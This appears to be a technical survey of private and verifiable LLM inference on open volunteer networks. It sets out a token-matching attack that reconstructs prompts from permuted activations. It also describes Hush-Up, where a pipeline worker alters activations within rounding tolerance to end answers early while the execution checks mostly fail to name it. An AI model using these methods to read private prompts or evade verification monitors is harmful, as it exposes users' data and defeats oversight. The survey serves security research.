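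These are a company's claims about its own method, and two of them are hard to reconcile. Buban and colleagues write that activations never appear in plaintext on the server, but also that the method saves time by leaving some operations in plaintext. They base its security on the "large combinatorial space" of possible transformations, the same argument that the designers of STIP, Centaur and PermLLM made.

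The condition also leaves little choice of transformation. SiLU, one of the supported functions, replaces each number x with x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The only reversible linear transformations that satisfy the condition for SiLU are permutations, which only reorder the numbers. If Nesa's transformation is linear, it must therefore be a permutation wherever the model applies SiLU.

Buban and colleagues analyse a setting in which a secret mapping replaces each token number with another from a vocabulary of up to 128,000, and an attacker sees the substitutes. The attacker looks for a mapping under which the model would have given the observed answers to the observed prompts. While the mapping stays the same, a common word always gets the same substitute, so an attacker with enough text could also count frequencies, as codebreakers do with a simple substitution cipher.

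### Matching tokens without undoing the shuffle

In *Hidden No More*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) guess the prompt token by token and check each guess against the shuffled data, so they don't have to search the enormous number of permutations for the right one. They give the details of this vocabulary-matching attack in a preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025).

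On plain activations, this is Qu and colleagues' left-to-right comparison without their shortlist of about 20 candidates per position. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, trying every token at each position takes at most V · N trials, compared with Vᴺ for guessing whole prompts.

Thomas and colleagues try tokens in order of how likely a language model ranks them to come next, and stop at the first match. This took about 100 trials per token on average, even though the vocabulary of Gemma 2, a Google model, has 256,000 entries. Reusing the KV cache of the tokens already found made the search about 20 times faster. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took two minutes.

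Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the attacker can't rely on an exact match. Instead, he adds up the absolute differences between two vectors and accepts a candidate if the total is below a threshold, which he sets in advance using 50 practice prompts.

An attacker can still compare a shuffled vector with an unshuffled one by sorting the numbers in both. For example, the shuffled result (7, 2, −4) and the true result (2, −4, 7) both sort to (−4, 2, 7). Shuffling hides each number's position but not its value, and a few thousand values are enough to identify a token.

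Shuffling the tokens doesn't help much either, because attention uses only the current token and earlier ones. Exactly one vector therefore depends on the first token alone, exactly one depends on the first two, and so on. The attacker compares each candidate for the first token with all the vectors, finds the match, removes it, and repeats the search for the second token.

Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With both kinds of shuffle applied, as in PermLLM, the attack recovered every token of the prompt in 99.0% to 99.9% of cases on Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% on Llama, depending on the layer. Unpredictable text such as a password would take more trials, but the number of trials for each token would never exceed the vocabulary size.

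### Which schemes the attack breaks

The researchers ran their experiments on activations they had permuted themselves, not on working copies of PermLLM, STIP or Centaur. They argue against these schemes on the grounds that each one reveals the same kind of data. The argument is most direct for PermLLM, where a party who knows the weights receives vectors shuffled in both ways.

In STIP and Centaur, the server has only permuted weights and no embedding table, so it cannot immediately run candidate tokens through the model. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models use the same table for the embeddings and the output head, so the server already has a permuted copy. With other models, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it serves.

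They did not break an unrestricted permutation, which can move any number in the N × d table to any other position. PermLLM uses this stronger shuffle for functions that act on each number separately, but the attack still works because PermLLM uses weaker shuffles at the other steps. Nesa's method is not among the three schemes they analyse.

STIP and Centaur also argued statistically that very little information about the original vector remains. They cited a theorem that a randomly transformed and permuted vector has, on average, a lower distance correlation with the original than a random projection of the vector onto a single number. Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. But the attacker has a list of candidates and only needs enough information to tell them apart, which even a single number might provide. Thomas and colleagues prove that a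 low distance correlation can coexist with nearly exact reconstruction. They also object that the theorem treats tokens one at a time and so ignores attention, which the attack exploits.

Combining a shuffle with a little noise looked more promising. Thomas and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share in the same order. Adding Gaussian noise of strength 0.01 to Gemma's input embeddings cut the score to 0.07 on shuffled activations, without measurably harming the model's answers. The same noise without a shuffle left the score at 0.93. They tested this defense against one attack with a retuned threshold, and they warn that an extended attack might still succeed. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits each was far less effective, leaving scores between 0.71 and 0.84 on shuffled data.

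### Dividing the tokens among nodes

The attack works best when one node holds the vectors of every token. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme of the same name in which no node holds them all. The scheme relies on tokens interacting only in the attention step, since the rest of a layer treats each token separately.

Cascade therefore divides the tokens into α shares and gives each to a computing node, which does all the separate work for its own tokens. For every pair of shares i and j, an attention node receives the queries from share i and the keys and values from share j. It returns a partial attention result oᵢⱼ, the highest attention score mᵢⱼ, and sᵢⱼ, the sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting mᵢⱼ. For each of its tokens, computing node i combines the partial results as a weighted average:

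oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ · exp(mᵢⱼ).

This equals ordinary attention over the whole prompt, so the model's answers don't get worse.

A computing node can read its own tokens because it receives their embeddings at the start, but it should not be able to work out the others. Thomas and colleagues give an example with ten tokens in clusters of two. Node 1 receives tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, node 2 receives 3, 4, 9 and 10, and node 3 receives 5 and 6. To work out the missing tokens from its vector for token 7, node 1 would have to guess them all at once. Thomas and colleagues estimate that this would take V⁵ trials, or about 10²⁷ for Gemma.

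That count is too high because node 1 already knows token 7 from its embedding. Only four tokens are missing, so V⁴ trials, about 4 × 10²¹, are enough. That is still too many for blind guessing, but the original attack needed only about 100 trials per token because a language model ranked the candidates. At that rate, four missing tokens would take roughly 100⁴, or 100 million, trials, each using only the model's first layer. A determined attacker could run that many, so gaps this short may not protect predictable text.

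Longer gaps give much better protection. With eight computing nodes and clusters of eight tokens, 56 unknown tokens separate one cluster from the next, far too many for any such search. Thomas and colleagues also trained a model to fill in the missing tokens from the vectors after the first layer. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.70 with four nodes and single-token clusters, but 0.22 with eight nodes and clusters of eight.

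An attention node sees data from two shares, so Cascade can split each share into m smaller parts for the attention step. With eight nodes and clusters of eight, the trained model scored 0.31 on an attention node's data at m = 2 and 0.24 at m = 4.

These scores measure how much of the prompt an attacker can reconstruct, but a small part may be enough to do harm. A run of eight tokens can contain a full name or a diagnosis. If a 10,000-token prompt were split evenly across eight computing nodes, each node would read 1,250 tokens, in about 156 such runs.

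The threat model assumes honest-but-curious nodes that know all the weights, and the security argument depends on each node seeing only its own data. If all the computing nodes pooled their shares, they could read the prompt. A smaller group could still recover much of it. With eight nodes, four alternate nodes would hold half the tokens, leaving gaps of only eight tokens for a language model to fill. In an open network, one person can register several machines, so a user would need some reason to believe that different people run the nodes.

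Thomas and colleagues say that Cascade offers no provable security. Their evidence for its security is that the attacks they tried recovered little, but a better model for filling gaps might recover more. A cryptographic proof would show that no one could learn the prompt without either solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible or breaking a stated assumption, such as that certain parties don't collude.

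### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the input. In the most common form for language models, the client splits every number into random shares. To hide the number 7, for example, it could send 62 to one server and 45 to another, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100. The shares add up to 107, which wraps to 7. Either share alone is random and reveals nothing about the 7.

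To multiply the hidden number by a known weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3. One gets 86 and the other gets 35. These add up to 121, which wraps to 21, the correct product. The servers can also add two hidden numbers without contacting each other.

Multiplying two hidden numbers x and y takes communication. A standard method prepares shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product in advance. The servers reveal only the differences x − a and y − b, which look random, and use

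xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

to compute shares of the product.

Language models also need functions such as softmax, which are hard to build from additions and multiplications and account for most of the overhead. MPCFormer replaces them with simple quadratic formulas and retrains the model, but accuracy drops noticeably. Puma fits a different polynomial to each section of the curve of GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU. This avoids retraining, but the servers still have to exchange many messages. Like Cascade, the method fails if the servers pool their data, but here one server's data alone reveals nothing about the prompt, not even a few of its tokens.

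### Homomorphic encryption and Cachemir

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server and no assumption about collusion. The client encrypts its data and keeps the key. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the client decrypts the result. For instance, the server can add an encrypted 5 and an encrypted 3 to get a ciphertext that decrypts to 8.

The security comes from random noise inside each ciphertext, which grows as the server computes. After a fixed number of successive multiplications, the server has to refresh the ciphertext with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping before it can continue. The server also has to approximate non-linear functions with additions and multiplications.

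Earlier systems of this kind mostly handled models that read a text in a single pass, or only the prefill of a generative model. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) handles token-by-token generation. The client holds a private prompt and the server holds a private model, and neither should learn the other's secret. Both are assumed to be honest-but-curious, or semi-honest.

Generating text one token at a time can leave most of a standard ciphertext empty. One ciphertext can have 32,768 slots, each holding one number, while the vector for a new token in an 8-billion-weight Llama model has only 4,096 numbers. Cachemir fills the empty slots with interleaved copies of the vector so that each operation performs more useful computation. This reduces the number of rotations, slow operations that move numbers between slots, by a factor of 7 to 2,500 compared with earlier methods.

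The server stores the KV cache encrypted. Cachemir packs the keys of many tokens into one ciphertext, so the server can compare a new query with all of them in parallel. It spreads each value vector over several ciphertexts so that the attention output is in the layout the next step needs. The server can add a new token's key and value with almost no extra work.

On CPUs, Cachemir ran 49 times faster than MOAI and 67 times faster than THOR, two earlier systems. With a GPU, it generates one token from Llama 3 8B in just under 100 seconds, so a 500-token answer takes nearly 14 hours. Borzunov and colleagues used three GPUs of the kind volunteers might contribute and generated about two tokens per second from a model almost nine times as large, without any protection for the data.

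Some hybrid systems save time by having the server do only the linear steps on encrypted data, while the client decrypts the results and computes the non-linear functions. The client could use these intermediate results to work out the model's weights, so some designers have the server add noise to the results and shuffle them before sending them. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also broke this protection. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries reveal exactly those properties of the layer that don't depend on the order of its outputs.

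### What each method costs

The BERT-Large and Llama 2 rows in the table are for a single pass over a 128-token prompt, while the Cachemir row is for generating one token. BERT-Large is an older model with 335 million weights. The times for Cascade, MPCFormer and Puma come from Thomas and colleagues, who designed Cascade.

| Method | Model | Time | Data sent | What protects the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
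| No protection | BERT-Large | 0.27 s | – | nothing |
| Cascade, 8 shares | BERT-Large | 1.58 s | 0.2 GB | gaps between tokens, if nodes don't collude |
| Puma | BERT-Large | 74 s | 27 GB | cryptography, if servers don't collude |
| MPCFormer | BERT-Large | 141 s | 33 GB | cryptography, if servers don't collude |
| Cascade, 2 shares | Llama 2 7B | 12.7 s | – | almost nothing: one node receives data on every token |
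| Puma | Llama 2 7B | about 5 min | – | cryptography, if servers don't collude |
| Cachemir | Llama 3 8B | under 100 s per token | – | cryptography, with a single server |

If Nesa's claim of "near-zero" overhead holds, a model under equivariant encryption would run almost as fast as an unprotected one, but the argument for the encryption's security is the same kind that failed for permutations.

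Cascade's lead on Llama 2 is less impressive because the test used only two shares with no further splitting, which exposes the whole prompt. The attention node that handles the pair of shares receives queries from one half of the prompt and keys and values from the other, and at the first layer it can match these to the vocabulary to recover the text. The BERT tests also used fewer machines than the design requires. Eight shares need 8 computing nodes and 64 attention nodes, but the test ran on 18 machines, so some of them must have acted as several nodes and received more data than a single node should. A deployment that ran every node on a separate machine might be slower.

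None of these methods verifies that a worker did its computation correctly. STIP, Centaur, Cascade and Cachemir all assume that the worker follows the protocol. A server computing on encrypted data could run a smaller, cheaper model, and the client would decrypt a fluent answer with no sign of the substitution. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes the incentive for dishonest providers to do this and proposes building a separate check on private inference, since cryptographic proofs of correct execution are still too slow for large models.

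## How open networks check their workers

A network can try to catch a worker that secretly runs a smaller, cheaper model by having another machine repeat the work and comparing the results. But two honest machines often get slightly different numbers, because computers round after every addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)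 cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the program always picked the most likely token.

Shi and colleagues measured the gap between two kinds of data-centre GPU, the A100 and the H100. They divided the distance between the two machines' activations by the size of the activation:

d(a, b) = ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖.

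After the first of five stages, results for 90% of prompts varied by no more than 0.46% on a Qwen model, 0.88% on Meta's Muse Glimmer and 0.38% on Google's Gemma 4. Software that fixes the order of every sum can remove this variation, but only among machines with the same hardware and serving program. Volunteers use different hardware, so a check in an open network has to accept small differences.

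### Completeness and soundness

Each worker leaves some evidence of its computation, such as a compressed copy of its activations. A check takes the evidence from all K workers and either accepts the result, rejects it and names a worker, or rejects it without naming anyone. Shi and colleagues define two properties of a good check. Completeness means that if every worker did its job faithfully, the check very probably accepts the result. Soundness means that if a worker did not, the check rejects the result and names that worker.

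A wider tolerance improves completeness but weakens soundness, because a worker can hide a small deliberate change among the rounding errors. Designers usually favour completeness because a network that punishes honest volunteers will lose them.

The simplest check is to have two or three workers run every request and accept the majority result, but this permanently doubles or triples the computation. A verifier, meaning a node that repeats the work to check it, can save time because it already has the finished answer. It runs the prompt and answer through the model together in one prefill instead of generating token by token. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. The verifier can also check only a random sample of answers, which is enough to catch a worker that always runs the wrong model.

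### TopLoc and the largest activations

A verifier needs the worker's activations for the comparison, but they take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to a fingerprint about a thousandth of the size. For every 32 new tokens, the worker records the values and positions of the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output.

Large numbers work best for checking because rounding affects them least. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Ong and colleagues generated the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers and then recomputed it. The exponents agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

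Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes. TopLoc instead fits a polynomial that maps each of the 128 positions to its value. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and decoding the positions takes another 2 bytes, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes. A 500-token answer needs 16 fingerprints plus one for the prompt, or about 4.4 KB.

The verifier runs the whole text through the model, finds its own 128 largest numbers, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the worker ran the right model, most of the results match the verifier's own values. At a wrong position, the polynomial gives an unrelated value. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much.

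When Ong and colleagues varied the GPUs, the number of GPUs and the attention software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. A different model produced at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply produced at least 67. TopLoc also detected a provider that promised 32-bit numbers but used 16-bit ones. It could separate 8-bit numbers from 16-bit ones only by a small margin.

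A provider can still cheat by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model once over the finished text and submitting genuine fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The gap hardly matters in Petals, because the client picks every token itself and the workers cannot substitute a text. Where the provider returns finished text, the verifier also has to check how the provider chose the tokens.

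In Token-DiFR, a checking method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed to pick tokens. In honest runs, they picked the same token over 98% of the time. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits. The method needs no stored evidence beyond the answer.

TopLoc's fingerprint comes from the last layer, so in the four-worker example a mismatch would show that something went wrong but not which worker was responsible. According to Shi and colleagues, TopLoc v2 replays the stages one by one after a failed check until it finds the first faulty worker. The verifier would recompute layers 1 to 20, compare the result with Worker 1's evidence, and move on to Worker 2 only if they matched. Each worker would have to leave evidence of its own output, and a full replay would take about as much computation as a second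 verification. Shi and colleagues give no figures for v2's computational overhead or accuracy.

### Activation-DiFR and random projections

A fingerprint can also draw on every number in the activation. In Activation-DiFR, the worker and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with k rows and as many columns as the activation has numbers. The worker sends f = Pa, where a is its activation. The verifier computes its own activation â and measures

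‖Pa − Pâ‖.

With k = 8, each of the eight numbers in the fingerprint is a different random mixture of all 8,192 numbers in the activation. Random projections like this approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. The hardest case was a Qwen model served on one type of GPU and verified on another, where the provider had stored the KV cache in 8 bits. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, and TopLoc needed 32. Like TopLoc, Activation-DiFR cannot show that the model wrote the text. But a provider has to run the promised model to produce a valid fingerprint, which removes the usual reason for cheating.

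These tests used single providers. In a pipeline, a worker shouldn't know P before it sends its activation to the next worker. Otherwise it could make a large change to the activation in a direction that P maps to zero, without changing the fingerprint. P has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so there are many such directions.

### TAO and the search for one faulty operation

TopLoc and Activation-DiFR compare an activation after many layers of computation, and both need someone the network trusts to make the comparison. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead lets any participant challenge a result, then narrows the dispute to a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication, out of the 1,000 to 5,000 in each model tested.

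For each operator they calculate how much error rounding could cause. If s is the exact sum of n numbers xᵢ and ŝ is the computed one, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of 8,192 numbers, γ is about 0.0005. This is the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a limit of about 4u√n holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, which gives about 0.00002.

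Actual errors are even smaller. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for every operator, and tripled them to leave a margin. For language models, the resulting limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

Before workers serve a model, its owner publishes hashes of the weights, the list of operators and the measured limits. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. A worker that runs the model publishes a hash of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands and the worker gets paid.

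A challenger who has rerun the model and found too large a difference from the worker's result starts a dispute. The worker divides the computation into parts and publishes hashes of each part's inputs and outputs. The challenger picks the first part whose output exceeds the limits, and the worker divides that part again. They repeat this until they reach a single operator whose input they agree on but whose output they dispute. With two parts per round, the search takes 13 rounds on Qwen3-8B. If the operator's output exceeds the theoretical limit, the worker loses immediately. Otherwise, a small committee reruns the operator and votes according to the measured limits, which works only if most of its members are honest.

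Yao and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by adjusting intermediate results just enough to change the next token. No attempt succeeded under the measured limits, and the system raised no dispute against 1,000 honest runs. When only the theoretical limit applied, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic. Most models run in 16 bits, where a single rounding can be up to 65,536 times coarser, so a worker could hide larger changes. One worker also ran the entire model in these tests. In a pipeline, the disputed operator would belong to a known block of layers, which should identify the worker.

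### VeriLLM and the lazy verifier

TAO relies on someone checking the workers' results. Most workers are honest most of the time, so a paid verifier could skip the checks, approve everything and almost always be right. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this unprofitable.

For each stage of a request, VeriLLM's scheduler randomly picks one worker and several verifiers, and anyone can confirm that the choice was random. The scheduler passes activations from one worker to the next and keeps a copy of each, and every worker signs a hash of its output. The verifiers start only when the answer is complete. They receive the same activations as the worker they are checking, so that worker shouldn't be blamed for an earlier worker's error. The same machines serve as workers and verifiers, and requests for both jobs look alike, which makes it harder for a machine to cheat selectively.

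Each verifier has to publish a hash of its own result before it sees the worker's. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, then tests the verifier by requesting its numbers at randomly chosen positions. A verifier that fails loses money. If a share α of its numbers is wrong, a verifier passes n tests with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. When a tenth of the numbers are wrong, 44 tests bring this probability below 1%.

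A worker can appeal a rejection to a larger group of verifiers. If the appeal succeeds, the verifiers who voted against the worker lose money, and if it fails, the worker pays for the second round. The scheme assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. One person can still register many machines, but each needs its own deposit.

Wang and colleagues compared a full-precision Qwen2.5-7B with a version stored at 4 bits. When a Mac and a gaming GPU both ran the full-precision model, 1,240 of the 3,584 numbers in an activation matched exactly. When the GPU ran the 4-bit version instead, 29 matched.

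According to the paper, verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, which is hard to accept. Its formula divides the prompt length by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. The main speed test used a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, for which the formula gives 80%. In that test, verification and the blockchain steps took up 3.5% of the response time. That share understates the computation used, because several verifiers work in parallel, each on its own GPU.

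It is unclear whether any open network relied on these checks in 2026. Parallax is a natural candidate to use VeriLLM, because the company Gradient is behind both, but Wang and colleagues tested VeriLLM only on a ten-node prototype. TopLoc comes mostly from the company Prime Intellect. Users can already run their own spot checks, as Karvonen and colleagues did on commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They have reason to, because some vendors' versions of the Kimi K2 model matched the developer's own only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of how the model calls external tools.

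### Zero-knowledge proofs

A worker could also prove mathematically that it ran the right model. It publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches a proof that these weights produce the output from the input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the inference. If the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, it is a zero-knowledge proof, and the owner of a private model can keep the weights secret from the verifier. The worker still sees everything it computes on.

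Proofs are slow to produce. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM needs 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof of one pass through Llama 2 13B. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but this is probably a mistake, because Yao and colleagues report that checking such proofs takes only seconds.

Ong and colleagues estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for the first step and 18 days for the second, assuming separate work for every token. In principle, one proof could cover a single pass over the finished text, as the other checks do, but even one proof takes 13 minutes at this speed. Most of these systems also convert floating-point numbers to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. In VeriLLM, a single honest verifier could overrule a dishonest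 group by proving that an error occurred. Wang and colleagues leave the development of proofs light enough for routine use to future work.

SVIP trains a small model to recognise whether the activations fit the input, which avoids both long proofs and a second run of the language model. It uses a secret to stop providers from faking the activations. A trusted party must train and regularly retrain the small model, and a provider might learn the secret by signing up as a client. Ong and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that SVIP wrongly rejects 3% of honest results and accepts 4.4% of false ones.

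| Check | What the worker stores or sends | Who repeats the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopLoc | 8 bytes per token | one verifier | 0.26 ms per token for the worker, 81 ms for the verifier |
| Activation-DiFR | from under 1 to about 7 bytes per token | one trusted verifier | one pass over the text |
| TAO | hashes, plus more in a dispute | any challenger, then perhaps a committee | 0.3% slower; a dispute costs the challenger about 0.4 to 1.2 passes |
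| VeriLLM | all activations between stages, plus hashes | several random verifiers per stage | 3.5% of the response time, plus the verifiers' GPUs |
| SVIP | 20 KB per token | nobody | 1.7 ms per token for the worker, 5.6 ms for the check |
| zkLLM | 11 MB per token | nobody | 803 s per proof |

The times for TopLoc, SVIP and zkLLM are for Llama 2 13B.

### How large a deposit has to be

A network that checks only a sample of answers has to set the penalty high enough to outweigh what workers gain from the cheating it misses. TAO and VeriLLM require workers to pay a deposit that a smart contract can confiscate.

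Suppose a worker gains g by cheating if it goes unpunished, and loses its deposit S if the network catches it and correctly names it. If this happens with probability q, the worker can expect to make

(1 − q)g − qS.

This is negative when q is greater than g/(g + S). If the worker saves $1 by running a smaller model and has deposited $99, cheating doesn't pay once q is above 1%.

The probability q also depends on how often the network names the right worker. If a network checks 5% of answers, detects 90% of the bad ones it checks, and names the right worker half the time, q is 2.25% and the deposit must be more than 43 times the gain. If the network never names the right worker, q is zero and no deposit is large enough.

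False alarms matter too, because honest workers also have deposits. With SVIP's 3% false-alarm rate, checks on 5% of answers and a $99 deposit, an honest worker would lose an average of 15 cents per answer. Yao and colleagues allow for this in their own condition, which assumes that a cheat keeps the savings even when caught:

S > (C − C′) / (d − ε).

Here C − C′ is the money saved by cheating, d is the chance of punishing a cheat, and ε is the chance of punishing an honest worker. If d is 5%, the deposit must be more than 20 times the savings when ε is zero, and more than 25 times when ε is 1%.

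None of this deters a saboteur who doesn't care about money. Yao and colleagues argue that a rational worker wouldn't attempt carefully targeted tampering because it costs far more than the fee for the job, but a competitor or someone with a grudge against the network isn't working for the fee. At q = 1%, such a saboteur can expect to spoil about 100 answers before losing the $99, at roughly a dollar per answer.

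### What the verifiers see

These checks do nothing to keep prompts private, since a worker that passes them can still copy every activation it receives.

The checks may even make the problem worse, because a verifier needs the data to repeat the work. A TopLoc verifier needs the full prompt and answer. In VeriLLM, first-stage verifiers receive both as plain text, and later-stage verifiers receive activations. With four stages and three verifiers per stage, 12 machines would handle the user's data in addition to the four workers. The scheduler would also keep a copy of the activations at every boundary, each about 164 MB for a 10,000-token prompt in the example model. TAO publishes only hashes, but a challenger still needs the input to rerun the model. Yao and colleagues suggest that a regulated intermediary could do the checking and keep the data confidential, but this would bring back a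 party that everyone has to trust. Attestation is another way to establish trust in a worker, and it doesn't require a second machine to see the prompt.

A network could limit the exposure by checking only test prompts that contain nothing private. This works as long as workers can't tell the test prompts from real ones. A worker that can reconstruct prompts from activations may learn to recognise the tests and then do honest work only on those.

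## A worker that alters activations within the permitted error

Every execution check in an open network tolerates small differences, because honest machines round their sums differently. A malicious worker can therefore make changes of the same size on purpose. Shi and colleagues tested this with an attack they call Hush-Up. One of five workers altered its activations by less than 1%, and in most cases the model stopped before producing an answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, the share of tasks completed correctly, which was between 70.83% and 98.33% without the attack, fell to an average of 2.96%. The checks rarely identified the worker responsible.

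A language model ends its answer with an end-of-sequence token, and the client stops generation when it picks this token. Hush-Up raises the token's probability at or near the start of the answer. Shi and colleagues chose this goal because an empty answer fails every task under any scoring method.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker controls only one worker, and authenticated links prevent him from altering what anyone else sends. He knows the weights of the whole model, but not which check the network uses or what its thresholds are. He receives activations rather than the prompt, and he doesn't need to reconstruct the prompt to carry out the attack.

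A malicious worker who doesn't know the verifier's thresholds has to estimate how large a change will go undetected. He runs his own layers on two types of GPU, measures how far the results differ, and keeps his changes within the 90th percentile of those differences. A check with a stricter limit would reject an honest worker on more than one prompt in ten whenever the worker and the verifier used those two types of GPU.

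The defenders benefit from the assumption that the attacker computes his evidence from the altered activations, because the check then examines the same numbers that the next worker receives. If a network didn't enforce this, he could submit evidence for the correct activations and send different ones. VeriLLM's scheduler prevents this by relaying the activations itself.

### Why direction matters more than size

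Suppose an activation has 10,000 numbers, and changing any one of them by 0.001 moves the end token's score up or down by 0.001. Rounding errors of that size mostly cancel, because they raise the score about as often as they lower it, and the score typically changes by about 0.1 in total. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all raise the score. The score then rises by 10, although each number has changed by the same amount as before.

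The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, which widens the gap further. Adding 0.1 to a token's score raises its odds by about a tenth, while adding 10 multiplies them by about 22,000.

This advantage grows with the square root of the number of values the attacker can change. In the four-worker example, the activations for a 100-token prompt contain 819,200 numbers, so a well-chosen change could have about 900 times the effect of a random one of the same size. This calculation is simplified, because later layers in real models transform and combine the changes nonlinearly, but it shows why limiting only the size of a change gives little protection.

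The attacker interferes only once, during prefill. Later workers compute and store keys and values from the altered activations, so the change affects every new token.

The worker has to compute a new change for each prompt, which can take several hundred passes through the rest of the model, so he needs enough hardware to hold the remaining layers. The delay might also make the client suspicious or lead it to choose a faster server.

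### The effect on the answers

Shi and colleagues split each of three models, Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, across five workers and made the first worker malicious. They took 30 problems from each of three benchmarks and ran every problem four times. The table shows the share of correct results in honest runs and under attack.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Muse Glimmer | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
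| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 98.3% → 0% | 93.3% → 3.3% | 92.5% → 7.5% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 84.2% → 0% | 95.0% → 0% | 70.8% → 2.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.0% → 0% | 95.8% → 3.3% | 85.0% → 10.0% |

Random changes of the same size moved no score by more than five percentage points, and some scores went up. No random change ended an answer within 30 tokens, while Hush-Up did in 92.31% of runs. Thirty problems per benchmark is a small sample, but the drops from the deliberate changes are far too large to be chance.

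Qwen always stopped at the first token. On maths problems, Muse Glimmer usually generated the fixed header that opens its responses and then stopped. Most of Gemma's answers ended within 30 tokens, but one repeated the word "own" until it reached the length limit of 1,024 tokens.

The attack worked from every position in the chain, keeping accuracy at or below 6.67% in a smaller test on the 30 maths problems. It also worked on three hardware configurations, and changes computed on one were about as effective on the others, so an attacker doesn't need to know which GPUs the other workers use.

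### What the checks found

Shi and colleagues tested TopLoc, Activation-DiFR and TAO, which compare activations with a recomputed reference, and SENTINEL, which avoids recomputation. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, designed it for training models across many volunteers' machines. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and keep a running average of the activations at each boundary:

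mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · h̄ₜ.

Here h̄ₜ is the average activation from all workers that run the same stage at step t, and β sets how slowly the running average changes. A verifier measures how far each worker's activations lie from this average in four ways, and flags the worker if any distance is unusually large. It adjusts the thresholds to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, for example below 1%.

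Shi and colleagues made attribution easier by giving each check the attacker's location. For TopLoc, Activation-DiFR and TAO, they first compared the last worker's output with that of a clean run. If the check rejected it, they tested the attacker's output the same way, and counted the attacker as correctly identified only if the check rejected that output too. For SENTINEL, they tested the attacker's output first.

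The table shows the share of attacked runs that each check rejected, followed by the share in which it correctly identified the attacker. The last row gives SENTINEL's false alarms on honest runs; the other three checks had none.

| Check | Qwen | Muse Glimmer | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopLoc | 47.78% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Activation-DiFR | 98.89% / 0% | 98.89% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TAO | 95.56% / 0% | 47.78% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
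| SENTINEL | 95.56% / 0% | 2.22% / 0% | 67.78% / 5.56% |
| SENTINEL, honest runs | 87.78% | 2.22% | 71.11% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the check never identified the attacker. Activation-DiFR is the clearest case, because it detected almost every attack but no error at the attacker's output.

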